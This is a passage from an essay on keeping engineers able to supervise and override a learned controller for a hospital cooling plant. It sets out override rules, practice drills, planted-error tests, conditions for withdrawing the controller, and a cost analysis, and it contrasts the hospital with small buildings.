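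Some operators switch off the automation altogether. Toronto's auditor found this at city arenas after energy retrofits, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Building operators need support*. One arena was saving $6,400 a year instead of the projected $33,600. The automation was one of the biggest problems, but the figures do not show how much of the shortfall it caused. A time limit on overrides would not help much there, because operators who distrust the system would keep renewing them. Their employer would have to find out why they distrust it.

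### Whether people and algorithms do better together

In the Norwegian trial, AI helped inexperienced doctors and made no significant difference to experienced ones. A hospital could reasonably expect a cooling plant controller's advice to help a new engineer more than one who has run the plant for 20 years, though nobody has shown this.

In the Polish results, the tool's apparent benefit depends on the comparison used. After the tool arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, 2.9 percentage points more than they found without it in the same months. But this was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before they had any AI. Their skills may have declined, with the tool making up for only about half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates. Either way, a building owner should measure how well staff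 perform before installing a controller, because a comparison made only afterwards may make the controller look more useful than it is.

Neither trial tested the algorithm without a doctor. In a cooling plant, it is easier to compare the engineers alone, the controller alone and the two together on forecasts than on control decisions, because the load depends mostly on the weather and the hospital's activity, not on who predicts it. Each morning, an engineer could write down the day's expected peak load, look at the controller's forecast, and then record a revised figure. After three months, the hospital would have about 90 forecast errors for each. If the revised figures were worse than the controller's, the engineers would have reason to defer to it more on ordinary days. The exercise would also keep them in practice at forecasting.

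### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI among the possible remedies for skill loss that still need study. They also suggest cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept a machine's answer. For example, an operator could write down a forecast before seeing the controller's.

An explanation can make staff trust a controller more without helping them notice its mistakes. Suppose engineers review 100 recommendations, 10 of which are faulty. The invented figures below compare two explanations with no explanation.

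| | No explanation | Explanation that only raises trust | Explanation that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted, of 90 | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| Faulty recommendations accepted, of 10 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Total accepted | 77 | 89 | 83 |
| Faults caught | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Both explanations lead engineers to accept more recommendations, and engineers might well rate both as useful. Only a test with known faults can distinguish the two explanations. A buyer could ask the supplier for the results of such a test, or run one on a training copy of the display.

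The safest explanations from a building system are probably those that staff can check physically. For example, an engineer can measure the temperature of the return pipe to check the explanation "I raised the water temperature because the return pipe reads 11°C."

### A regime for a hospital's cooling plant

Suppose a hospital has four chillers, and any three can handle the cooling load on the hottest day. A learned controller chooses the water temperature and how many chillers to run. The BMS can take over with written rules at any time. Six engineers cover the shifts under a chief engineer. The limits and intervals below are starting points for discussion with clinical staff, not taken from a hospital standard.

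#### Overrides

| Override | Who may make it | How long it lasts | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the whole plant to written rules | Any shift engineer, without asking | Until the chief engineer ends it | Chief engineer restarts the learned controller by hand |
| Change a setpoint | Any shift engineer | 4 hours, renewable once | Written rules take over if nobody responds |
| Lock off a machine for repair | The engineer doing the work | Until that engineer removes the lock | The machine never restarts by timer |
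| Loosen a safety limit | Chief engineer and a second engineer | 24 hours | The old limit returns |

Suppose a nurse reports at 14:00 that an operating theatre is humid. The engineer finds that the controller has raised the chilled water to 9°C, which saves energy but removes less moisture from the air. She confirms the reading with a separate thermometer, sets the water to 6.5°C and records what she saw, what she measured and when the colder water should no longer be needed: "Theatre 3 at 68 per cent humidity, water 9°C on both thermometers, surgery until 17:00."

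The override will expire at 18:00, and the BMS warns her at 17:30. The operation is running late, so she renews it until 22:00. The chief engineer must approve any further renewal, because a problem that lasts more than eight hours may mean the controller's limits are wrong.

Engineers should also be able to give "the controller looks wrong" as a reason for an override. RealPage's rule, which doesn't accept simple disagreement as a reason, could hide errors in the model. In an emergency, the engineer acts first and writes down the reason before the end of the shift. At shift handover, one list shows every override, including any motor that somebody has switched to "Hand" at the machine.

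Control returns to the learned controller only after the water has stayed within its limits for 30 minutes and two independent thermometers agree to within 0.5°C. The setpoint then moves in small steps.

#### Practice

| Exercise | How often | What it tests or practises |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the day's peak load before seeing the controller's figure | Daily, by one engineer | Prediction |
| Diagnose an unfamiliar fault on a simulator or from old records | Monthly, by each engineer | Detection |
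| Start and stop chillers by hand for two hours, choosing the order | Every three months, by each engineer | Takeover |
| Run the plant on written rules | One day a week | The fallback mode |
| Run the plant for four hours with the control network off | Once a year, in cool weather | Takeover by the whole team |

Three months is slightly shorter than the gap after which the pilots in the 1971 experiment had lost much of their ability to reason through a flight. The weekly day on written rules does not replace the hand drills, because the BMS still makes the decisions on that day. The hospital should also vary the day of the week, so that the rules run in different conditions.

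New engineers need more than this schedule. In *The Human Role Behind Building Automation Performance*, Williams argues that operators learn what is normal for a building over months and years, not from the installer's training at handover. He offers no data, but if he is right, a new engineer could start learning this by spending the first summer working alongside an experienced one.

#### Checking the checkers

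Once a month, somebody outside the shift team puts a false reading or a bad recommendation into a copy of the control display, which cannot send commands to the plant. The engineers know that such tests happen but not when. If they catch all 12 in a year, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 78 per cent of errors like these, since

0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

Twelve tests are too few to judge any one engineer, and using them for discipline would encourage staff to warn each other.

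Twice a year, a technician who does not work for the controller's supplier checks the thermometers. Once a year, an engineer from another hospital reads 20 override records and examines 20 busy afternoons without overrides, which may contain errors that everyone missed.

#### Withdrawing the controller

The plant returns to written rules automatically if an independent thermometer reads more than 1°C above the limit for ten minutes, or if the controller receives no new readings for ten minutes. The chief engineer keeps the controller off until a review is complete if any of these happens:

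- the plant reverts twice in a month for the same unexplained reason
- the supplier changes the model without notice
- the team catches fewer than nine of the 12 planted errors in a year
- two or more of the six engineers have gone four months without a hand drill

The last two conditions can require the hospital to withdraw a controller that is working perfectly. That risk gives managers a financial reason to release staff for training. If the weekly run on written rules fails, the hospital should leave the controller on, keep an engineer at the plant and repair the rules first, because withdrawing the controller would make things worse.

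### What the regime costs

The time adds up quickly, even though each exercise is short. Each hand drill needs a second engineer to watch.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Daily forecasts, 5 minutes each | 30 |
| Fault exercises, 1 hour each | 72 |
| Hand drills, with an observer | 96 |
| Annual test by six engineers | 24 |
| Weekly review of overrides, 1 hour each | 52 |
| Planted errors and outside review | 26 |
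| Total | 300 |

At $60 an hour, this costs $18,000. Suppose the plant would use 3 million kilowatt-hours a year under written rules, and the learned controller saves 10 per cent, which is within the range that Luo and colleagues measured. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the saving is $36,000. Running on written rules one day a week loses a seventh of that, or about $5,100. The regime therefore costs $23,100 of the $36,000, before the hospital pays the controller's supplier.

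This calculation slightly understates the case for the controller, because a hospital needs engineers who can run the plant by hand even with conventional controls. The savings can also be much larger. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes a 31-day trial in which a predictive controller cut the energy use of rooftop cooling units by about 40 per cent, while a watchdog program screened its setpoints. But Blum, who described the trial, said that savings depend more on how bad the old controls were than on the quality of the new ones, and that coordinating with the operators took time and effort. A hospital with poor written rules should improve them first, since this would save energy and give it a better fallback.

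Drills carry their own risk. Suppose each of the 24 hand drills has a 1 in 2,000 chance of interrupting the cooling. That adds about 1.2 per cent a year. Suppose also that a real takeover happens once every five years, and that practice cuts the chance of failure from 20 to 5 per cent. The drills then prevent

(1/5) × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.03

failures a year, or 3 per cent, and are worth doing. If the chance of an interruption were 1 in 500 per drill, they would cause 4.8 per cent and do more harm than good. The hospital should therefore hold drills on mild days, when no long operations are under way and the spare chiller is ready, and stop if the water warms by more than 1°C. Engineers can practise the riskiest faults on a simulator.

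### Why a small building may not need experts

A small office cannot afford to keep staff able to check its automated system and take over from it, and probably shouldn't try. If the office spends $6,000 a year on heating and cooling and a learned controller saves 10 per cent, the $600 saved would pay for ten hours of an engineer's time. Even one hour of practice a month would cost $720 a year, more than the controller saves.

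A failure that lasts a few hours also poses little risk to the office. A plain thermostat that takes over automatically requires no staff practice, works at night and is unaffected by staff turnover. An expert who visits twice a year might remember the building less well than its caretaker does. ACHR News' *Better Off Without Us* suggests that even owners of larger buildings may have expected too much of the people who run their complex systems.

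The fallback thermostat has to be independent of the main controller. It needs its own sensor and wiring, fixed upper and lower temperature limits, and a timer that cancels overrides. Once a year, a contractor can switch off the main controller to check that the thermostat takes over. Between visits, the caretaker needs only a separate thermometer and a number to call.

A small building can still have occupants or contents that cannot wait for a contractor. A clinic that stores vaccines might need a second cooling unit and an alarm that rings somebody's phone, and a care home might need portable heaters that its staff know how to use.
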